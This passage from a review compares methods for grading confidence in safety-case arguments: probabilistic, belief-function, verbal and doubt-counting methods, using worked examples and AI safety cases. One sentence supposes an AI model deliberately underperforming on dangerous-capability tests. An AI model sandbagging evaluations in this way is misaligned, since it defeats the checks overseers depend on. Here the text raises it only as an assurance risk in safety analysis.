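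The bound also falls as the list of hazards grows, from 0.81 for two hazards to 0.56 for 20. Nešić and colleagues consider this realistic, and it is if the extra hazards are real additions with some doubt about each, but not if somebody has only divided the old hazards more finely. Each added hazard multiplies the bound by about 0.98, so a case with 100 hazards and good evidence for every one would get about 0.11, close to the 0.08 for a two-hazard case with no evidence for one hazard. Nešić and colleagues accept that the approval threshold must depend on a system's complexity, which makes it hard to compare the bounds for different systems.

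Dropping the terms with false premises also understates confidence when the evidence is diverse. Engineers add a second line of evidence because the first might be wrong, but Nešić and colleagues argue that if a conclusion can still hold when a premise is false, the argument contains a premise it doesn't need. Treating testing at 0.95 and static analysis at 0.90 as two necessary premises gives 0.855, which is less than the confidence from testing alone. The method suits the crack detector, whose top claim needs A, B and S. With full belief in the rule, the method gives 0.513, the same as the cumulative rule.

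Wang and colleagues revised the belief-function approach of Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche in 2019. Nešić and colleagues write that the revision allows at most two premises per step, so that assessors combine fewer beliefs at a time, and they doubt that real safety cases can meet this condition. An author could split a long step into nested pairs, but the nesting would be another arbitrary choice. For instance, if an assessor averaged each pair with equal weights, a hazard paired with a summary of 20 others would get half the total weight instead of 1/21.

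### What a passed test is worth

A method can pass all these tests without being accurate. For example, a rule could report the lowest confidence anywhere in the argument. Its figure would reveal a missing proof, stay the same when a hazard is split into parts with the same confidence, and respond to doubt about the hazard list. But the rule would give 0.60 both to the crack detector and to an argument with 20 independent parts, each as doubtful as S. The cumulative rule would give the second argument almost no confidence. The counterexamples cannot settle which rule to use because they show that a figure should fall but not by how much.

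Nešić and colleagues also designed their method to handle these examples and then tested it on them. The method handled them as intended, but a fair test of its accuracy would need arguments the researchers had not seen.

A failed test is not conclusive either, because a technique might work well on typical arguments and fail only on extreme ones. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but reply that showing it would take studies of ordinary analysts and ordinary arguments. Another defence is that somebody has to judge confidence anyway, so an imperfect calculation is better than none. They answer that a number can be riskier than a verbal judgement of the same quality, because readers may trust it more. They also do not accept that a systematic procedure must give a trustworthy answer. They claim only that nobody had shown these uses of probability theory and Dempster-Shafer theory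 to be reliable enough for decisions about critical systems, not that either theory is wrong.

### Three tests of real use

Graydon and Holloway propose research that would go beyond invented examples, such as testing repeatability by having several suitable people apply the same technique to the same argument. If their results differ widely, the technique is not measuring confidence. Agreement would not prove that it is, since a technique that always reported "medium" would be perfectly repeatable.

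Cyra and Górski used an experiment with students, and Barrett and colleagues used a panel of language models, to test how repeatable individual judgements are. Neither study tested whether different analysts would reach the same confidence in a whole argument.

Another proposal is to test whether harmless differences between arguments change the result. Several people would write acceptable arguments for the same system, and assessors would apply the technique to each. For the crack detector, one author might make a single claim about the test images while another makes separate claims for rust, paint and lighting. If the results differed greatly, that would mean they depended on the author's style. This would be a fairer version of the scope test because the researchers would not choose the differences themselves, so nobody could call them contrived.

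The most demanding proposal is to compare past confidence figures with later accidents and incidents. If higher confidence did not go with fewer of them, Graydon and Holloway would conclude that the technique was not measuring confidence in safety. They recognise that accidents are rare and that companies usually keep safety arguments confidential. Regulators should also keep the systems with the weakest arguments out of service, so the remaining systems might all have confidence figures between 0.95 and 0.99. It would take a very large record to tell whether those differences predicted anything. Researchers could make faster progress with smaller claims that somebody will soon check, such as whether a component will pass its next independent test or whether a site trial will confirm S.

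## Grading claims without probabilities

The methods described so far need a probability or a belief for every leaf, and trustworthy figures are hard to find. An assessor can instead describe each claim with a word, such as "uncertain" or "high", or count the doubts the developers have removed. These grades usually take less work, but they may not help the detector's owner decide what to do next.

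### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues grade a claim by the strength of the knowledge behind it. An assessor calls a claim true or false only if that knowledge is strong, and otherwise calls it uncertain. Strong knowledge must meet four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence points one way and is plentiful and representative enough, and somebody has looked for counterevidence |
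| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for biases and hidden assumptions |
| Source | The evidence comes from trusted people without a conflict of interest, or such people have verified it |
| Method | People applied recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved the new ones |

If the knowledge is weak, an assessor can still treat the claim as an assumption, as long as somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. In the original crack detector example, an assessor can assume that the photographs cover at least the areas an inspector would have visited, because people can check the photographs.

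The values then pass up the argument. A claim that needs all its subclaims is false if any of them is false, and uncertain if none is false but at least one is uncertain. If one subclaim is enough, the claim is true when any of them is true. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the sideclaim, which is the justification for a step. If the sideclaim is true, the claim takes the value determined by its subclaims. If the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain.

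For the crack detector, Hafver and colleagues treat A as true because the test evidence is clear and statistically valid, and they assume B is true. S is uncertain, so the top claim is too. The assessment takes little work because the assessor answers four questions at each leaf and sets no weights.

A failed site trial would not change the verdict. If the trial showed that experts miss many cracks in photographs, S would be false, but a false justification also leaves the top claim uncertain. This holds even though a detector that only matches those experts probably misses many cracks too. To change the verdict, the author would have to enter the trial separately as evidence against the top claim.

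The scheme handles Graydon and Holloway's masking examples well. One uncertain hazard among 21 makes the claim about all of them uncertain, and splitting a well-controlled hazard into ten doesn't change that. However, the scheme never accumulates small doubts. In the earlier argument with 256 leaves, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being false, every leaf might count as true. The top claim would then count as true as well, although the chance that all the leaves hold is only 8 percent.

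*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* objects that logical treatments of assurance arguments typically deal with whether claims are true, not with confidence in their justification. Hafver and colleagues partly avoid this objection, because an assessor may use "true" only for a claim with strong justification. But two claims called "true" can still differ greatly in how well they are justified.

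Hafver and colleagues see no need to rank the uncertain claims, because they would not accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it. They do give a formula that would allow a ranking, in which 0.5 stands for complete ignorance:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

In this formula, C is the claim, A is the whole subargument and B is the justification. For the crack detector, P(A) is therefore the probability that subclaims A and B are both true, 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and P(B) is the 0.60 for S:

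0.855 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.713

The cumulative rule gave 0.513. This formula's result is 0.20 higher because it gives the top claim an even chance of being true if S is false, which is too generous for this detector. The formula still ranks the owner's options in the same order as before. A larger set of test images that raised subclaim A to 0.99 would raise the result to 0.735, and a site trial that raised S to 0.95 would raise it to 0.837. Hafver and colleagues mention this kind of sensitivity analysis but warn against using the formula because they object to false precision.

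They have not yet tested their method on real cases. But industry guidance already includes graded knowledge. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) suggests three-valued logic for large arguments and cites a DNV recommended practice that sets explicit requirements for the strength and objectivity of knowledge about new technologies.

### Nine words for belief

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) describe a small programming language of that name for grading claims in words. They worry that people misread numbers, for instance by taking a confidence of 0.93 to mean a 7 percent chance that the system will fail. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) adds that two experts might disagree over 0.62 and 0.71 but readily agree that their belief is "moderate".

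The current version of Certus has nine levels on a scale from −1 (the claim is surely false) to 1 (it is surely true). Each level is a fuzzy set, meaning that a value can belong to it partly.

| Level | Values that belong fully |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 |
| Very high | 0.8 to 1 |
| High | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Low | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Uncertain | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Skeptical | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Opposed | −0.8 to −0.5 |
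| Very opposed | −1 to −0.8 |
| Reject | −1 |

For all but the two extreme levels, membership falls to zero over the next 0.1. A value of 0.45 therefore belongs fully to "low" and half to "high".

The author writes a rule for each step of the argument. Diemert's example is the claim that a car's adaptive cruise control does not reduce safety while it is disengaged. The first subclaim is that the system will not request braking or engine torque. The second is that the system can affect the car only through braking and torque. If belief in the second subclaim is at least "high", the parent claim takes the level of the first. Otherwise, it takes the lower of the two levels.

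The first subclaim rests on a hardware interlock, rated "high", and on the behaviour of the software, rated "low". A built-in rule called FUSE combines them by scoring the nine levels from −4 to 4, averaging the scores and rounding towards zero. "High" scores 2 and "low" scores 1, so the average of 1.5 rounds to 1, which is "low". The second subclaim has no supporting evidence, and the doubt raised against it is that the system might unintentionally affect the car's electronics. Diemert assigns a "low" belief to this doubt, which the rule for that step converts into a "skeptical" belief in the subclaim. Because "skeptical" is below "high", the parent claim takes the lower of "low" and "skeptical", which is "skeptical".

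A reviewer can read this rule and dispute it, which is harder to do with a table of conditional probabilities. The software also checks the rules before running them, for example to confirm that a credible defeater reduces belief in the claim it challenges. The rules can get long, because a step with two subclaims has 81 combinations of levels. Certus therefore provides shortcuts such as MIN, which takes the lowest level, and FUSE. Diemert and Weber report that about a fifth of the steps they examined needed a custom rule.

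The shortcuts can bring back familiar faults. If 20 hazards are rated "very high" and one is rated "reject", FUSE gives "high" for the claim that all 21 are under control, while MIN gives "reject". FUSE also treats the nine levels as equally spaced, as averaging the grades on a scorecard does.

If a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to 0 on the Certus scale and a confidence of 1 corresponds to 1, the crack detector's values for A, B and S are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. A is "very high", B is on the boundary between "high" and "very high", and S is on the boundary between "uncertain" and "low". The top claim needs all three, so MIN is the natural choice, and it gives "uncertain" or "low" depending on the word chosen for S. An author who used FUSE and chose the more favourable words would get "high".

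### Whether words avoid false precision

Grading confidence in words avoids some false precision. Assessors don't have to justify choosing 0.62 over 0.71, and readers are unlikely to mistake "high" for a measured frequency. But someone still had to decide that "high" starts at 0.5 on the Certus scale, and a rule that requires at least "high" belief has as definite a cut-off as a numerical pass mark. If assessors use only the nine standard words and compare them by rank, the fuzzy sets do little more than order the words.

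Words can also mislead in ways that numbers don't. In ordinary English, a "low" belief in a doubt suggests that the doubt is probably unfounded, but in the current version of Certus, "low" is above zero, so the doubt is more likely to be right than wrong. If the assessor of the cruise control had meant that the doubt was unlikely, the correct word would have been "skeptical" or "opposed", and the result for the parent claim would have been "uncertain". The "fair chance" of success at the Bay of Pigs led to the same kind of misunderstanding, although Certus has published definitions.

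A scale with only three values has fewer boundaries, but each one matters more. Suppose two assessors disagree slightly about whether a trial with forty inspectors is large enough to establish S. Using probabilities, they might report 0.85 and 0.90. Using three-valued logic, one may report that the top claim is true and the other that it is uncertain. Verbal grades therefore avoid false precision in the result but can hide it in the definitions and cut-offs, so an assurance case should include those beside the grade.

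### Counting the doubts removed

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) proposes that confidence in a claim should grow as people identify reasons to doubt it and remove them. The method later became known as eliminative argumentation, and the doubts are defeaters like those in Assurance 2.0. In an example from *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), developers conclude that a program is reliable because static analysis found no coding errors. The analysis may have missed some coding errors, which is a doubt about the evidence. The program may also have timing or design errors that static analysis cannot detect, which is a doubt about the reasoning.

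The method grades a claim by the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. Suppose a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that makes every run through it fail. One successful test that runs through three of the blocks removes three of the four doubts, so the grade is 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues call this grade a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, who proposed testing theories by trying to eliminate them. They stress that 3/4 does not mean a probability of 75 percent. A grade of 2/4 also can't be simplified to 1/2, because 2/4 leaves two doubts open and 1/2 leaves one.

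fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that displays such counts on a GSN diagram. In its example, the top goal has a count of 15/29. Users enter the counts at the leaves and give each goal a weight, and the tool calculates weighted sums for the goals above. It then converts the counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. By this conversion, a longer list of doubts means less uncertainty, even if nobody has examined the new ones. That is a departure from Goodenough and colleagues, who treat an open doubt as missing information.

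A deeper problem is that the arithmetic gives every doubt equal weight. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it only for ranking. Cohen put the tests for a given class of hypotheses in order of importance, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed four tests therefore had better support than one that passed three, but the grades did not show how much better. Eliminative argumentation has no such order, so removing either of two doubts gives 1/2, even if one is far more serious.

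Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubts differ in importance, and reply that authors should leave trivial ones off the list. This discourages padding but doesn't distinguish a serious doubt from a moderate one. They give an example in which the same claim and evidence get either 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how someone lists the doubts. They advise looking at the number of doubts left, which is one in both cases. Graydon recommends renaming the measure and studying its validity carefully.

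If an assessor lists six doubts about the crack detector and removes all but the one about S, the grade is 5/6. It would also be 5/6 if the site trial had settled S and the only remaining doubt concerned a few mislabelled image files. Before anyone thought of the doubt about S, the grade would have been 5/5, which Goodenough and colleagues would call total confidence. They acknowledge that nobody can list every defeater, just as nobody can list every hazard. As a result, a team that searches hard for doubts may get a worse grade than one that barely looks. Partial progress on a doubt also leaves the count unchanged because, as Herd, Heinemann and colleagues observe, a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or has no effect on it.

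Removing a doubt about a claim differs from supporting the claim. Certus has two versions of FUSE. The first follows the eliminative view and counts the removal of a defeater as support for the claim. In the second, removing a defeater only restores the belief it took away. If the direct support for a claim is rated "uncertain" and its only defeater is rejected, the first version gives "high" and the second gives "uncertain".

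The list of doubts is more useful than the count. A British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and according to the accident report, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. Searching for doubts, or defeaters, is meant to challenge such assumptions. Diemert, who has prepared and reviewed many assurance cases in industry, describes at least one where doubts found this way delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. Language models may help find doubts that nobody has listed. Diemert cites a study by Viger and colleagues in which a generative model suggested defeaters for real cases, and people judged about a quarter of them useful.

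### Separate confidence arguments

Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 that authors keep the reasons for confidence out of the main argument. In an example that Graydon reproduces, the main argument is that an insulin pump is safe because its makers have dealt with hazards such as low blood sugar and allergic reactions. Marks on the argument's diagram, called assurance claim points, identify individual steps, pieces of evidence or items of context. Each mark leads to a short confidence argument that the step has credible support, that the authors have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. A gap is acceptable if counterevidence is unlikely to exist or the safety argument hardly depends on it.

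For the crack detector, the author would attach a confidence argument to the step from the test on images to the top claim. The argument would identify the missing comparison between photographs and real structures but could not show that the gap was acceptable. The owner would learn more from this than from "uncertain" or 5/6. But someone who read only the main argument would miss it, whereas S is a visible part of an Assurance 2.0 case.

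The method has no rule for combining the confidence arguments, so readers have to judge how much doubt remains overall. It can also require a lot of writing. Goodenough and colleagues note that in a very large case, authors may have to prioritize the points with the highest likely risk. The method does not measure that risk, so authors need another way to rank the points.

### Choosing what to investigate

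The table compares the results for the crack detector. It assumes that a larger set of test images raises A to 0.99 and that a successful site trial raises S to 0.95, which the three-valued method counts as true.

| Method | Now | After more test images | After a successful site trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued logic | Uncertain | Uncertain | True |
| Certus with MIN | Uncertain or low | Uncertain or low | High or very high |
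| Count of doubts removed | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Confidence argument | Unacceptable gap at S | Unacceptable gap at S | No unacceptable gap |
| Cumulative rule | 0.513 | 0.535 | 0.81 |

Every method supports the site trial, and the first four do so without a calculated probability. The choice is easy because only one serious doubt is open. Suppose the assessor also considers B uncertain, and the owner can settle only B or S. Under the cumulative rule, establishing B would raise confidence in the top claim to 0.57, and establishing S would raise it to 0.855. Three-valued logic gives "uncertain" and the count rises by one, whichever is settled. Certus with MIN still supports settling S, because S has the lower level.

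If the claims are independent and all necessary, establishing the least certain one brings the largest gain under the cumulative rule. The owner then only needs to know that S is weaker than B, which a verbal scale can show if it has enough levels. But when costs differ, the owner also needs the size of each gain, which a ranking doesn't give. If settling B costs a tenth as much as the site trial, the owner has to compare a gain of about 0.06 with one of about 0.34.

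## Applying a method in practice and using the result to decide

An assessor needs a probability for every part of the argument to work out that settling S would yield a gain of 0.34 and settling B only 0.06. For the crack detector, this takes three judgements and a multiplication. Published assurance cases contain hundreds of claims and pieces of evidence, so the time assessors spend has to be weighed against however useful the numbers prove to be.

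### Hours of work

In June 2026, Diemert and Weber estimated how long three methods take to apply by counting the decisions each method requires and assuming a time for each decision. Their model argument has 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence, a size based on six published cases that average about 370 claims, defeaters and pieces of evidence. In the table, n is the number of subclaims in a step.

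| Method | Decisions per step | Decisions per piece of evidence | Total, worst case | Total, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 9ⁿ | 1 | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network (Hobbs and Lloyd) | n + 2 | 1 | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer (Idmessaoud and colleagues) | 2n + 3 | 2 | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

In the worst case, the assessor sets every input by hand. With Certus, that means writing a line for every combination of its nine words. In the average case, a software tool supplies defaults for four out of five steps, and the assessor makes only one choice at each of those steps.

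The hour totals are based on five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step. Diemert and Weber chose both times by intuition and timed no users. Evidence takes up 11 of the 13 or 14 hours for the first two methods and 22 of the 26 hours for Dempster-Shafer. Dempster-Shafer looks slow mainly because an assessor gives each piece of evidence two ratings, and each rating is counted as five minutes. An assessor who read each piece of evidence once and then gave both ratings would finish the argument in about 15 hours.

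The model therefore shows little difference between the methods in ordinary use. In the worst case, however, the same assumed times give about 18 hours for the Bayesian network, 34 for Dempster-Shafer and 94 for Certus, although the paper reports 270 for Certus.

Diemert and Weber also designed Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for assurance cases. The assumption that one step in five needs a full set of inputs comes from an analysis of Certus, and they applied it to the other two methods. The model covers a single pass by one person. A panel of five would need five times as many person-hours, plus any time spent on disagreements, and some of the work has to be repeated whenever the system changes. However, most of the estimated time is for judging evidence, which a careful reviewer has to do with or without numbers.

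### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, most often in the car, aviation and defence industries. They found the interviewees, who averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, through their own professional contacts.

| Way of gaining confidence | Interviewees who had used it |
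|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Questioning each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| Separate confidence arguments | 3 |
| Counting the doubts removed | 3 |
| Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory or Assurance 2.0 | At most 2 each |

Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86 percent confident the system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the figure. Others thought a number with no basis was worse than no number, because people who don't know the method may trust it. Some doubted that experts could turn a good understanding of a process into a probability.

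Thirteen interviewees named extra work as an obstacle to assessing confidence, 12 named poor guidance, and 10 named the difficulty of interpreting the result. Diemert and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a calculated confidence of 0.82. Nobody can tell whether that is enough to deploy the system, or whether raising it to 0.87 with more work would be enough.

Eleven of the 13 critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Only two interviewees had. One was positive, and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why few people use these methods than of how the methods perform. The one supporter had found that experts give more useful answers when they react to a provisional figure, even a wrong one, than when they start from nothing. Starting with a figure probably makes the task easier, but it may also keep the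 experts' answers close to that figure.

Sixteen of the 19 critics thought that assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended, counting reviews and checklists as assessment. Fourteen had used the results of assessments to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy it.

### One company's change of method

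Between 2010 and 2016, the software company QNX prepared six editions of its operating system's assurance case. Each edition had two versions, a Bayesian network for the company's own safety engineers and a GSN argument for auditors, and the auditors accepted all six. For the 2018 certification, QNX's engineers gave up the network and switched to eliminative argumentation. Chris Hobbs, who had helped design one of the Bayesian methods, wrote the company's account.

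According to BlackBerry QNX, the new approach uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. In previous years, the assessors had asked whether programmers published static analysis results with each code change, and the programmers had said yes. When the assessors asked if anyone could think of a time when this had not happened, some programmers said it had worried them for a while. They always published the results with the first version, but not always when a reviewer sent the code back for changes. Another search for doubts showed that customers did not always receive the regular list of safety-related bugs on time.

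The company fixed some of the problems immediately and sent the certification body 13 requests for time to deal with others. It also saved work, because a single case now satisfied both the auditors and its own engineers.

QNX's experience is good evidence for searching for doubts, but weaker evidence against using numbers. QNX changed the question it put to its engineers when it dropped the network, but it could have asked the new question and kept the network. Hobbs also accepts that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes. But a Bayesian network calculates only with the doubts that people have entered, and six editions of QNX's network had not prompted anyone to mention the ones Hobbs describes. In 2019, the company was still exploring whether to quantify its confidence in evidence and the weights of subarguments.

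### How much confidence is enough

The interviewees' question about 0.82 and 0.87 came up in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe the case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The plan required the software that shuts down the reactor to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this claim with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

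Nobody had stated how much confidence the original claim needed, how far the evidence fell short, or how confident the regulators were in the claim they accepted. A British study group later discussed a rule that developers should be as confident as reasonably practicable, to match the existing rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, but nobody had adopted the confidence rule by 2011. The main international standard for programmable safety systems, IEC 61508, ties its integrity levels to failure probabilities but gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system meets them.

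Most proposals for calculating confidence don't include a pass mark either. In his thesis on Certus, Diemert argues that no single level would suit every system, because the right level depends on the risk and how much of it the organisation will tolerate. He advises against requiring "certain", since experts would then have little room to express doubt, and suggests "high" or "very high" might do. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) likewise recommends that each project set its own expected degree of confidence for each important property.

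Diemert's most useful advice is to set the pass mark before assessing the evidence. Otherwise, analysts may come under pressure to choose a mark just below the result they already have. Assessors who know the mark in advance can still adjust their inputs to reach it.

### Spending less where less is at stake

Several industries use graded levels of required work instead of a numerical pass mark. The aircraft software standard DO-178C has five levels, from A for the most critical software to E, and the car industry's ISO 26262 has four. A higher level requires more evidence and rigour. The standards in effect set how much work is enough, but they do not convert it into a probability that the resulting claims are true.

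Bloomfield and Rushby think numbers can help decide what to leave out at the lower levels. In the earlier example of testing and static analysis, leaving out the static analysis would save its cost but increase the doubt tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 percent, if the two were independent. A team might accept that for a passenger entertainment system but not for flight controls.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* argues that calculating confidence is unnecessary for the most critical systems if their developers already intend to do everything they can. It concludes that a number is more useful for less critical systems, where it could help a team decide when to stop assurance work. It also notes that the most capable AI models have no equivalent of DO-178C, so their developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

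Engineers have other ways to choose what to leave out. Daw, Beecher and Holloway have discussed the same trade-offs informally, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it would be interesting to compare the two approaches. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the calculation leads to better choices than experienced engineers would make without it.

### Allowing for a wrong argument

A decision-maker usually cares more about the risk from the system than about confidence in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two with a formula like the earlier worst-case bounds, but with estimates in place of upper limits:

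R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Here, P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is an estimate of the risk without the argument. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in an argument that a system causes an accident on one demand in a million, and thinks that the rate would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong:

R = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051

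The overall risk is about five in 100,000, or 51 times the claimed figure. The chance that the argument is wrong accounts for 98 percent of that risk. The formula also shows which improvements would help.

| Change | Overall risk per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Reduce the risk if the argument is right to one in 10 million | 5.0 |
| Raise confidence in the argument to 0.99 | 1.1 |
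| Reduce the risk if the argument is wrong to one in 10,000 | 0.6 |

If the risk when the argument is wrong falls tenfold, the total risk falls by nearly nine-tenths. Developers can achieve this with a backup that works even if the main argument fails, such as the hardware system at Sizewell B. Bishop and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar backup within the argument itself, using a series of weaker claims to fall back on if the first is false.

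R(not ok) is the difficult input, because it describes a situation the argument was meant to rule out. The most cautious assessor sets it to 1, which gives the earlier bound of p + x − px, where p is the claimed limit and x is the doubt.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a common shortcut that such a bound can test. An engineer who wants to claim a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand collects enough evidence to be 99 percent confident of one in 100,000, then treats the one-in-1,000 claim as certain. In the worst case, the probability of failure is slightly over one in 100, about ten times the claimed figure. The next table gives the confidence needed to make the shortcut safe.

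| Stronger claim used to support one in 1,000 | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| One in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| One in 100,000 | 99.901% |
| The system never fails | 99.9% |

The engineer needs at least 99.9 percent confidence in the claim, however strong the claim is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call this approach's conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until the system has a long record without failures.

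The bound is often far too pessimistic, but excessive optimism is also common. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting extremely low accident rates often turn out to be wrong. His 2024 paper with Bishop and Povyakalo cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong they can be. A regulator who assumed that P(ok) was 1 would leave the possibility of such errors out of the calculation.

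### Seven components of an AI safety case

High confidence is also hard to reach in an argument with many parts. Barrett and colleagues worked out what it would take for the incident-response claim, that an AI developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim needs seven inputs: a probability for each of three subclaims, a sideclaim for each of those, and a sideclaim for the step that joins them. If all seven have the same confidence c, an overall confidence of 95 percent requires:

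c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.9927 (product rule)

7c − 6 = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.9929 (sum of doubts)

For 95 percent confidence overall, each of the seven inputs needs a confidence of about 99.3 percent. Barrett and colleagues invented values of 60 to 90 percent to illustrate the method. They expect 99.3 percent to be extremely difficult to justify for claims about people, procedures and future attacks. The seven inputs also belong to a small part of a larger safety case. If the whole case had 70 such inputs and needed all of them, each would need about 99.93 percent. Even 95 percent overall might be too low where the possible harm is severe.

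The calculation assumes that the argument holds only if every part holds, and that the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues say the result could improve if developers found several different lines of support for the same claim, or used the safety case to argue directly for a limit on the probability of harm. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

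Adding a second, independent argument could raise confidence considerably. If two independent arguments each gave 80 percent confidence, multiplying their doubts (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) would give 96 percent confidence overall. But an AI developer would have to show that the arguments were independent, and two sets of tests on the same model could easily share a flaw. For example, if the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, adding more tests of the same kind might not help.

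The 99.3 percent figure is also useful for planning. A team with a single overall target can work backwards to see what each part would have to achieve. If the evidence for a part could never be strong enough, the team can look for a different argument before spending months on it.

### Choosing which doubts to investigate

Barrett and colleagues also propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Defeaters that threaten the soundness of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved right. Developers then rank the rest by a score:

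score = (probability weight × probability + impact weight × impact) / (effort weight × effort)

The probability is the chance that an investigation would confirm the defeater. The impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the investigation refuted the defeater. Effort is a judgement from 0 to 1. The table shows their example, with invented inputs and every weight set to 1.

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
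|---|---|---|---|---|
| New types of attack have gone undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers under pressure may keep the model online | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developers would investigate the first defeater before the second, but its impact contributes very little to its higher score. Without impact, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. A defeater that was 90 percent likely to be right, had no effect on confidence and took an effort of 0.5 would score 1.8 and rank first.

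Barrett and colleagues notice that the impacts are much smaller than the probabilities and advise developers to test different weights. An impact weight of 10 would raise the first defeater's score to 2.58 and put the trivial doubt in second place. The ranking therefore depends on the weight, and they have no method for choosing the weight. The score also treats the defeaters as independent, although one test might settle two of them.

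The formula adds together two different reasons to investigate a defeater. A high probability is a reason to investigate early, because the developers may have to redesign the system. A large impact matters if the defeater turns out to be wrong, so it would make more sense to multiply the impact by the chance that the defeater is wrong. The expected gains in confidence would then be 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.020 for the first defeater and 0.35 × 0.03 ≈ 0.011 for the second. A team could list these gains beside the probabilities and the effort, and let its members decide how to weigh them.

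Ranking doubts does not help with a doubt that nobody has raised. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, one by the team itself, one by experts elsewhere in the organisation and one by outsiders. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm the system was safe.

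### Showing the result to the person who decides

The executive who approves a system may have little technical training, so Barrett and colleagues suggest a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among independent reviewers and the calculated confidence. In their mock-up for an AI model, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect the executive to ask why. If the four ratings were averaged, the executive might not notice the low one and ask about it.

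They also prefer to state the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety. Patients are more willing to take a drug when they hear that it has a 90 percent chance of causing no side effects than when they hear that it has a 10 percent chance of causing them. Stating both would be more neutral, since giving only the more alarming version also steers the decision.

### A pass mark or a guide

A team can set a minimum confidence figure for accepting the system, or use the figure to find weak parts of the argument and compare ways to strengthen them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the second use, which is safer because a bad estimate usually does less harm. An error in the inputs might lead the team to waste some money on the second-best test, whereas the same error in an acceptance decision could put a dangerous system into service.

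But a comparison does not tell the team when to stop, and somebody eventually has to approve the system or reject it. For the crack detector, the owner could derive a pass mark from the costs. Suppose relying on the detector would save $100,000 in site inspections, but missed cracks would cost an extra $300,000 in repairs if the top claim were false. Relying on it pays only if the expected loss is less than the saving:

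300,000 × (1 − confidence) < 100,000

The confidence must therefore be above two-thirds. It is only 0.513, so the owner should keep sending inspectors. A larger set of test images would not change this decision, because even complete certainty about A would raise the confidence only to 0.54.

The site trial could change the decision. If it settled S completely, there would be a 60 percent chance of a favorable result, which would raise confidence in the top claim to 0.855. Relying on the detector would then have an expected gain of 100,000 − 300,000 × 0.145 = $56,500. After an unfavorable result, the owner would keep the inspectors and gain nothing. The trial is therefore worth up to 0.60 × 56,500 = $33,900. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the interval that belief functions gave for S.

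| Confidence in S | Confidence in the top claim | Best choice without the trial | Most the trial is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
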